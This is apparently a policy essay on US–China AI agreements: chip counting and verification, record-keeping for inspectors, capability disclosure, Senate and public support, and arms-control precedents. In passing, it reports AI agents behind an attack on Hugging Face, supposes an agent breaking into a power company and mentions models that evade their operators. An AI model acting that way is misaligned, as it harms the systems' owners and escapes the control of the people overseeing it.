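The American company xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips when it opened in 2024, which made it one of the largest AI clusters in the world. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate for training, 100,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

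*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the limit at 10²⁴. The hidden chips could exceed that in about seven hours, but they would need about three days to reach the 10²⁵ limit in another proposal and over nine months to reach the 10²⁷ limit in the other two. A 10 percent error would therefore defeat a strict limit but might be tolerable under a loose one.

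Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. It has located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. The invented stock of a million is thus close to the real Chinese figure, but nobody has shown that the error is as small as 10 percent.

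Hidden chips also need space, power and cooling, which are harder to conceal at larger scale. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that stands out on a building of that size, so satellites can usually find them. A thousand need only the sort of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 in one place but do not rule it out. Splitting them among a hundred ordinary-looking buildings would make them much harder to find, and Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.

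Waiting makes the error in the first count larger. If a hypothetical stock of 1,000,000 chips doubled every year, it would reach 8,000,000 in three years, and a 10 percent error in a first count then would be 800,000 chips. A count now with the same percentage error, followed by tracking, would keep the uncertainty at 100,000 chips. A declaration now without tracking would help less, but it would give later inspectors one figure to check against old invoices and shipping papers.

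### What inspectors could not recover

Some evidence would survive without any declaration. Commercial satellite companies keep old images, so an inspector in 2030 could probably work out when a big data centre went up in 2026. Invoices, tax records and power bills would help to show who owned it. Inspectors could also count any chips still in their racks as easily in 2030 as they could today.

Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what the chips did. A power sensor installed in 2030 cannot measure a training run from 2026. To re-run part of an old job, inspectors need the training data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way, as well as details that an engineer might not think to keep. Baker and colleagues explain that the same model can give different answers to the same question depending on which random numbers the computer drew, which other questions it was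 processing at the time and, because of rounding, the order in which it added numbers. A company can manage all of this if it prepares, but otherwise inspectors who get a different result may be unable to tell fraud from ordinary variation.

The laboratories have reasons to throw such records away. Training data can contain medical files or state secrets, and some American companies offer customers a service that keeps no record of their questions. Cost is a small obstacle, since Baker and colleagues calculate that storing usage data for a month would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. A government could order its companies to preserve records now without showing them to anyone, or could hand over a sealed declaration to be opened later.

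AI development leaves no physical evidence as durable as nuclear waste. North Korea could not change the rate at which its plutonium decayed, but a company can delete its logs in seconds or write false ones. A developer that prepared its history in 2030 would know what inspectors wanted to ask and could tailor its account to suit. An account it had to commit to in 2026 would be harder to tailor, because the developer would have to guess at questions nobody had thought of yet.

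People's memories may last better than files. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. It would be hard to get that many people to tell the same false story to an interviewer. But people change jobs and forget details, and Baker and colleagues expect the research to need fewer people as AI takes over more of it.

### Checks that need no history

The case for waiting is stronger than the North Korean example suggests. South Africa dismantled its secret nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, before publicly admitting that it had ever had them. IAEA inspectors could still check its past uranium production, largely because the country had kept detailed operating records and let them see everything. A government that wants to prove its honesty can therefore make up for a late start, but it is less clear that Washington or Beijing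 would want to.

Many rules also concern only the present. If China agreed in 2030 that no data centre would train a model above a certain size, inspectors could fit sensors to the chips that year and monitor them from then on, whatever the chips had done in 2026. Baker and colleagues point out that some rules need even less. Inspectors can confirm that a company ran the model it says it ran by checking only that job. To verify a cap on total computing power, they need declarations of who owns which chips, but not of how the owners use them.

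New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, or stop production if tracking failed. They don't address whether governments would be willing to do this, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

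Under such a system, the untracked chips of 2026 would become a smaller share of the total each year as they wore out and newer ones replaced them. In the invented example, 100,000 hidden chips are 10 percent of the estimated opening stock but little more than 1 percent of 8,000,000. But better training methods would let the remaining hidden chips do more. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, also an invented rate, 100,000 old chips could do after three years what 800,000 could at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such progress to make hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement, because ever smaller sites will be enough to break it.

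All of these checks need some declarations. Someone has to tell inspectors where the chips are before they can attach sensors, and even a perfect record of the known chips wouldn't show whether there are others. Delaying declarations would do the least damage to an agreement about how companies use chips they openly own, and the most to a promise that nobody has a secret reserve.

Secrecy may also become less of an obstacle. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. If he is right, a government that refuses to declare its chips today might accept a more private method in five years. That is a reasonable case for delay if someone is building the tools in the meantime, but the US–China accords do not commit either government to doing so.

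### Counting computers and measuring abilities

The calculations so far have covered hardware, which is suited to accounting because a chip is in one place at a time, takes a very specialised factory to make and draws power when it works. A finished model, however, is a file that its owner can copy to a computer in another country without changing the number of chips in the original country.

An inspector cannot tell from a count of chips what their owners use them for. Even an accurate record of the calculations in a training run is only weak evidence of the model's capabilities, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. A developer might also make an old model more dangerous by giving it better tools, without a large new training run.

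Test results need their own baseline, and it goes out of date quickly. A list of Chinese data centres from 2026 would still be useful in 2030, because many of the buildings would still be standing. The scores of the best Chinese model of 2026 would by then be a poor guide to what Chinese models could do. They would still show how fast the models had improved and how strictly Chinese testers had marked them when nobody was checking the testers' work.

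Inspectors could check an old score by testing the same model again. Suppose Beijing declared in 2026 that a closed model had completed 10 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks, and the developer kept a copy of the model. If inspectors ran the same tasks in 2030 and the model completed 60 percent, they would have to work out whether the first testers had lied or had used a weaker set-up.

Inspectors could test a model without taking a copy of it. In a method called confidential computing, each side puts its secret material, the model or the test questions, into a protected part of a computer, which releases only the result. Britain's AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The hardware is still too easy to attack for two rival states to depend on it. If companies preserve their models now, inspectors could still test them once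 the hardware is secure enough, which would be impossible if the models were deleted.

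## Would Congress and the public support an accord that discloses no capabilities?

Donald Trump did not need a vote in Congress for anything he agreed with China in 2026. A president can promise to hold talks, open an emergency line or keep humans in command as part of ordinary diplomacy. Support from Congress and the public matters more if he wants to legally bind the country, make American companies hand over test results, or reach an accord that his successor will keep.

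### From treaty to handshake

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents have three other ways of reaching an agreement with a foreign government, and each asks less of Congress:

| Route | What Congress does beforehand | Binding in international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present consent | Yes |
| Congressional–executive agreement | Both houses approve by ordinary majorities | Yes |
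| Sole executive agreement | Nothing, if the president already has the necessary powers | Yes |
| Non-binding understanding | Nothing | No |

Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers by the second route. All the US–China understandings on AI appear to belong in the last row of the table.

Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, a president may not oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. A ceiling on training runs for military AI might fall under that rule, but a threshold notice probably would not, because it sets no limits.

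Capability disclosure could still involve Congress for more practical reasons. The US government relies largely on companies to share test results voluntarily, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A president could probably tell Beijing about a model that its developer had already announced. Regularly exchanging unpublished results would be much safer legally if a new law authorized it, so an accord that includes disclosure may need more from Congress than the present ones do.

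Congress is supposed to hear about most agreements even when it has no vote. Under the Case–Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress strengthened in December 2022, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new international agreements, with the texts of those that have taken effect. The amended act also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. It covers any other non-binding instrument, however minor, if either committee's chair or senior minority member raises it in a letter to the secretary of state.

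The September texts on the dialogue and the incident channel look significant enough to qualify under the act, but government lawyers might argue that two separately published statements are not an instrument. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is harder to bring under the act because there seems to be no text to send. The act also exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies make under their own authority. If the two militaries arranged to exchange threshold notices through their crisis-communication group, the foreign affairs committees might never receive the terms under this law.

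### What verification did for Senate votes

No US–China AI agreement has come before the Senate. Its votes on nuclear treaties are the nearest guide, and they do not show a simple preference for inspections:

| Treaty and year of vote | How each side could check the other | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | National technical means | 80–19 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Declarations and inspections | 93–5 |
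| Threshold and peaceful explosions treaties, 1990 | Measurements at the other side's test sites | 98–0 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Worldwide sensors and, once in force, inspections | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, 2003 | No system of its own | 95–0 |

The two treaties that passed in 1990 make the best case for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they applied the same limit to single peaceful explosions. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests using distant earthquake sensors. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of equal size. Officials and seismologists argued for years about how much to correct for this, and the Reagan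 administration accused Moscow of likely violations.

Each side had promised in 1974 to give the other geological data and the true sizes of some past tests, which would have helped to settle the argument. But the promise took effect only on ratification, and the Senate was unwilling to act while the doubts remained, so the Soviet data stayed in Moscow.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. New protocols followed in June 1990, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously that September. The protocols resolved the main objection, but the Cold War was also ending by then. Bad timing had hurt the treaties earlier too, because President Carter pursued a complete test ban instead.

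Verification mattered to the INF vote too. In May 1988 Senate leaders delayed the debate until negotiators had settled disagreements over what inspectors could examine. But the treaty also required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and it came from Ronald Reagan, whom few senators could accuse of being soft on Moscow.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 despite a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. Opponents said the network would miss very small explosions. They also doubted that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing, and no information about Russia or China could have settled that doubt. Relations between President Clinton and the Republican majority were very bad, months after his impeachment trial. The Senate voted after only a few days of hearings and debate, although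 a majority of senators had asked to postpone the vote.

The Moscow Treaty shows that verification can matter little to political support when other conditions are right. The treaty added no inspections, although inspections under an earlier treaty were still taking place. A Republican president had negotiated it, relations with Russia were fairly good, and it required only reductions that the US government wanted to make anyway.

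### Hawks have an easier time

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that presidents with a dovish reputation have to make more concessions at home to win support for arms control. Hawkish senators can reassure the public by endorsing an agreement, and can ask for something in return. Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 fits the argument. His administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for work on nuclear weapons while it courted Republican votes, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26.

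In survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks told some respondents about a conciliatory move by a hawkish president and others about one by a dovish president. Respondents had more confidence in the move when a hawk made it, and the hawk kept an advantage over the dove whether the effort succeeded or failed. The experiments varied who made the offer but not how well each side could check the other, so they don't show how much inspection or disclosure would affect public support.

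Trump should benefit from this effect. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If he proposes joint guardrails, voters may assume that he has a hard-headed reason. But Kreps told ABC News that aggressive joint action with China would be very difficult because both governments have said AI is valuable for global competition.

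### What voters want from an accord with China

The poll most favourable to an accord is YouGov's survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted on 10–14 September 2026 for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce catastrophic risks. According to *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report by 余, 79 percent said that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats served American national security. Support was higher among Democrats, but about three-quarters of Republicans agreed. Asked to choose between managing AI's risks responsibly in cooperation with China and advancing AI as fast as possible, 85 percent chose cooperation.

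The wording of the questions probably raised support. The first question grouped AI with nuclear risks and bioterrorism, so a respondent who worried mainly about nuclear war would also have answered yes. The second paired cooperation with the word "responsibly", so a voter who wanted strict safety rules at home and no dealings with Beijing had no obvious answer.

Other pollsters got more mixed responses when they mentioned the race with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most people in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A Politico poll found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reported that respondents were split on whether it was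 acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

Americans are less divided about safety rules when the question leaves China out. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent were against. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

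The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a bipartisan majority of survey respondents already favoured one international limit, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet still backed five proposals for domestic rules. However, they had thought about the subject more than most voters do. The questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) described AI programs that had broken regulations, given wrong information or treated groups unfairly.

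Few Americans trust China. In May 2026, 16 percent of adult citizens had a favourable opinion of Xi and 44 percent an unfavourable one, according to YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026). The America's New Majority Project, which polls for political campaigns, reported in 2024 or earlier that 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. After respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted American development to go as fast as possible rose, but only to a third.

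Many voters must hold both views. If 79 percent of a group support working with China and 74 percent of the same group expect it to break an agreement, at least 53 percent do both. The two figures come from different surveys, years apart, so the true overlap could be smaller or larger. Someone who holds both views would naturally want a way to check China's conduct before supporting an accord. It is less clear what that person would think of Washington telling Beijing about American models in return. The results above concern cooperation, speed and trust, and none of them measures how support would change if the accord included such an exchange.

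### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every senator voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. A congressional–executive agreement would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and so at least four Republicans. Trump would also be asking a Democratic Congress to approve his bargain after an election in which more than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

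Many Democrats already want a stronger agreement than Trump has negotiated. On 23 September, the day before he and Xi met at the White House, 17 Democratic senators wrote to him in support of talks. They asked for common standards on testing, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. Nothing the two presidents published that week included standards or verification.

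Reaction to the September summit divided mostly along party lines, but AI was not the main cause. Steve Daines, a Republican senator, praised Trump and Xi for working constructively and added that the United States must keep its lead in AI. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China". He was complaining about farm purchases and rare earths, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, but he could easily make the same accusation about AI.

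Some Republicans have moved closer to the Democrats on the danger of AI. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee under the outgoing majority, hoped that the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, called for international guardrails that include China. He said it was obvious what would happen if American companies accepted guardrails and China did not, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. Fitzpatrick had just lost his seat, so he will not have a vote on the matter.

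Trump's announcement of joint guardrails in November came as members of both parties were attacking his administration's chip export policy. The attacks followed an admission by the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia that he had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Licensing records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, complained on social media that the country had neglected safeguards in order to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips to catch up, according to KSL's *As US pushes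 to 'win' AI race*.

### Naive, or generous with secrets?

Trump's Treasury secretary, Bessent, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If he later asked Congress to trust a Chinese promise to hold back, under an accord that nobody can check, opponents would quote that remark.

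The charge that the present accords are naive is weak because the United States has given up so little for them. If Beijing stops answering the incident channel, Washington loses only the channel, since it hasn't closed a data centre or delayed a model in exchange. The charge would become serious if the joint guardrails slowed American companies, because China could then secretly breach them and pull ahead.

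Disclosure invites the opposite attack, that it gives secrets to Beijing, and the chip dispute shows that this attack could be popular with both parties. Its strength would depend on what was disclosed and when. A notice about GPT-6 Astra would have reached Beijing only a day before OpenAI's own announcement, so a hostile committee chair could hardly have called it a lost secret. An early notice about Claude Mythos Preview would have been much harder to defend, because Chinese officials would have learned of the model weeks before most members of Congress.

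Congress also has reason to complain that it lacks information. The Center for American Progress describes a non-public framework under which the administration controls the release of frontier models, and reports that Congress and outside groups have demanded its publication. Lawsuits also seek its publication. A Chinese state television post in early September similarly argued that Washington should make its companies' rules public and audit them before asking China to disclose risks. The administration could answer both criticisms by publishing the framework, without giving Beijing anything that Americans didn't also receive.

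Domestic legislation might make disclosure abroad easier to defend. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, wants outside experts to evaluate advanced models, according to WFTV. In the House, Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. If laws like these passed, committees would know what companies had found before any notice went to Beijing. They could then specify what officials may share with China, or might equally forbid them to share anything.

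A quiet, vague understanding avoids most of this trouble. No senator has to vote for it, and there are no test results for an opponent to call a gift to China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a related point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He said that both governments may want to start with something relatively easy to show results and build trust, and that a farm deal could also help Trump at home after the midterm losses. Leaving out disclosure therefore probably makes an accord easier to sign.

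### The next president

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump will leave office in January 2029. An accord that depends on the rapport between two men is unlikely to outlast their time in office. A successor could drop a non-binding understanding without announcing it, by sending nobody to the next meeting.

A president could withdraw from the accord even if it had a large Senate majority or good verification. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences by 88 to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of building a banned missile. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had detailed declarations and some of the most intrusive inspections any country had accepted, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within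 its main limits. But the Obama administration had treated the deal as a non-binding commitment and knew the Senate would not approve it as a treaty. Trump, who had campaigned against it, abandoned it in 2018.

The Iranian case suggests that verification cannot make up for missing political support. The INF Treaty had both and lasted 31 years. Political support may therefore matter more than verification to an accord's survival, and disclosure would help mainly if it increased that support.

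Capability disclosure might win support for an accord by giving a new president something to judge it by. Suppose that between 2027 and 2029 Beijing sent four notices that a Chinese model had crossed a capability threshold, and American agencies later confirmed three of them by examining models that Chinese companies released. An official who wanted to keep the accord could show Congress three confirmed warnings and their dates. Under the present terms, the same official could show only that meetings had taken place. But if the agencies found a fifth Chinese model that had crossed the threshold without a notice, opponents would have the evidence they needed to end the accord.

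## Is an accord without capability disclosure better than none?

Defenders of the 2026 accords argue that a limited agreement today is worth more than a thorough one that neither government would sign. Few of them claim that the accords achieve much, but they point out that Washington and Beijing held no official talks on AI in the previous two years. Rival powers have made limited agreements before, on warships, missiles, hacking and biological weapons, so there is some evidence on how such agreements turn out.

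### The case for taking what is on offer

The chance to agree may not last. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that there would never be a good time for US–China diplomacy on AI, but 2026 was much better than 2024. One reason, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is that Trump is confident the United States is ahead and so is freer to approve talks. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right on both points, a president who waits for a treaty could end up with neither a treaty nor talks.

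In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes what the talks could do without a treaty. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each government makes its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it fears accidents, and the two exchange information where that helps. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Sheehan would probably share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. In return, American officials might learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

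Sheehan also argues that talks convey information that no document contains. If Washington hears nothing about Chinese safety work, it will assume there is none, and American developers will feel free to cut back on safety work too. After a day of technical discussion, American experts can usually judge whether their Chinese counterparts have thought about a risk, which an official's claim to take it seriously doesn't prove. For example, a team that can't explain how it would test whether a model evades its operators probably has no such test.

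This recovers a little of what the accords leave out, because it shows how well the other side understands a danger. But a delegation could understand a danger well and still conceal a model that poses it. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

The incident channel has a more concrete benefit, because officials who already know whom to call can start explaining within minutes if an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, would add non-binding safety guidelines and limited exchanges about attempted misuse. Common guidelines would make it harder for criminals to get around refusals by switching to the other country's models.

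Even a vague promise gives each side a standard to appeal to. If a Chinese drone with no person in command attacked a ship, American diplomats could quote what Xi said in Shenzhen about human control. They could protest without such a promise, but a government finds it harder to dismiss its own leader's words than a foreign complaint.

The last claim is that small accords grow, because officials get to know each other, a procedure works once or twice, and the governments become willing to add harder commitments.

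### What MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire disagree about

In a July 2026 Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander argue for keeping the talks modest. Technical experts would meet regularly to share methods for assessing and reducing a few risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. The model is the 2024 nuclear statement, since each president wanted humans in control for his own reasons and officials negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

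They contrast this with the views of Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. According to them, he thinks one goal of the dialogue should be agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. But the phrases they quote come from two passages in McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that make different points. In one, he explains why the nuclear statement is no template for agreements that would constrain China, which China is much less likely to accept. In the other, he predicts what Beijing might want from negotiations if the American lead were much larger.

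McGuire advised against seeking any safety agreement at the May summit, because he thinks nobody could verify one now and China would probably not keep it. He would hold a narrow dialogue while tightening export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then be frightened enough to bargain, and it would have reason to comply because it would know that superior American models might detect cheating.

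The two sides therefore agree on most of what should happen next. Both want narrow talks that leave out export controls, and neither expects a binding deal soon. They disagree about the long-term goal. McGuire eventually wants enforceable constraints and considers talks without pressure ineffective. MacCarthy and Schonander reject arms control as the goal and would not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, though they accept that the talks might cover red lines after a period of confidence-building.

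One problem with McGuire's plan is that China might hide more if it fell two years behind, because Chinese strategists have long argued that openness favours the stronger state. China might still sign an agreement out of fear, but it would then have a stronger motive to deceive inspectors.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a harder line, supporting talks but opposing any signed commitments. It warns that a friendly dialogue could lead to limits that only one side obeys. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of five powers. Japan pulled out in 1934 and started building freely, after the others had spent a decade designing their navies around the caps. The September accords set no caps, so this objection applies to Trump's proposed guardrails but hardly at all to the incident channel. R Street itself recommends crisis channels.

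Opposition to the talks themselves is rarer. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal said in Semafor that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property and that he doubted China was trustworthy. Republican Senator James Lankford supported the administration's approach. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China, according to a September column in Jewish World Review. The column set a modest goal for the talks, which was for each side to see enough of what the other fears about AI, and how it manages those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

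### Why the navies stopped colliding

The best precedent for a practice-only accord grew out of dangerous encounters at sea. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped one another, and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the American carrier Essex, and the bomber's whole crew died.

Moscow accepted Washington's proposal for talks in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after two rounds of negotiation. Ships had to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. Each side also had to warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities. Neither side had to disclose how many missiles its ships carried or how far those missiles could fly.

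Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. But in 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

The agreement also gave the two navies a standard to appeal to. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out," and they did, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016).

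The navies handled complaints quietly. The American side kept a rubber stamp for papers meant only for American and Soviet eyes, according to a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two annual reviews in the mid-1980s saw a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot. The meetings continued even when Washington had cut off other military contacts, although in 1985 the Americans postponed one by six months after a Soviet sentry killed a US Army major in East Germany.

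It is unclear how much of the fall from 100 to 40 was due to the agreement. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) says both sides wanted the agreement because they feared a collision would escalate, their surveillance operations had come to resemble each other, and relations had generally thawed. These factors might have reduced the harassment somewhat even without the agreement.

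Capability disclosure would have added very little to the 1972 agreement, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing and which flag it flew. An AI intrusion is harder to attribute. The traffic may arrive through rented servers in a third country, and the victim cannot tell from a log whether a spy, a criminal or a runaway agent sent it. Even OpenAI needed nine days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. An AI channel would therefore have to carry evidence about who did what.

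### The same idea in Chinese waters

In January 1998, the United States and China agreed to consult regularly on safety at sea. Their agreement was weaker than the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement because it lacked detailed rules and a system of signals between ships.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two countries did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until that September, in Guam. Redden and Saunders record that other military contacts stopped for over a year.

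In another confrontation, in March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable, and two of them stopped directly in front of it. Only one was a navy ship. The others were two civilian patrol vessels and two cargo ships. Pedrozo argued that a copy of the Soviet agreement would fail because it would bind navies and leave out the boats that did most of the harassing.

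In November 2014 the two defence ministries added rules for encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. The text of these rules was much closer to the Soviet agreement. Yet in October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before.

According to Redden and Saunders, China's motives explain its dangerous manoeuvres better than any gap in the rules. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and uses the manoeuvres to discourage it. The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, both wanted to sail and spy anywhere, so the same rules protected both. Pilots on both sides could see the 2001 collision coming, and a full exchange of aircraft specifications would not have prevented it.

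In a Brookings memo, Rush Doshi found that the two countries had rarely used their crisis lines, even after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the 2001 collision. He blamed Beijing for most of the failure but saw some grounds for hope, including that a stronger Chinese military would worry less about revealing its weaknesses. There has been some progress since, including face-to-face talks in August 2026 between General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command and Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Pacific Command, which UA.News reported were the first in two years.

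This record gives two reasons to worry about relying on the AI channel. First, companies run most of the agents that might cause an incident, so a channel between governments has the same weakness as a naval agreement that leaves out fishing boats. Second, a channel helps only with events that both sides regret. If Chinese intelligence deliberately sent an AI agent into an American network, Beijing would have no reason to report it and would probably deny it if Washington called.

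### What happened after the hacking pledge

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. The promise was a statement of intent only, and it did not cover ordinary espionage for national security.

Nine months after the pledge, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, said that China appeared to be keeping its word. It cited a figure from the security company FireEye that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years, but that period began more than a year before the pledge.

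FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Of those break-ins, 182 hit networks in the United States. Activity began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit in September 2015, and dropped again just before the visit. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the visit American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

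Hacking also continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

American accusations grew later. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and senior US officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. Doshi's memo also describes limited agreements on cyber issues as abrogated. American officials could cite the pledge, but there is little sign that doing so changed what China did.

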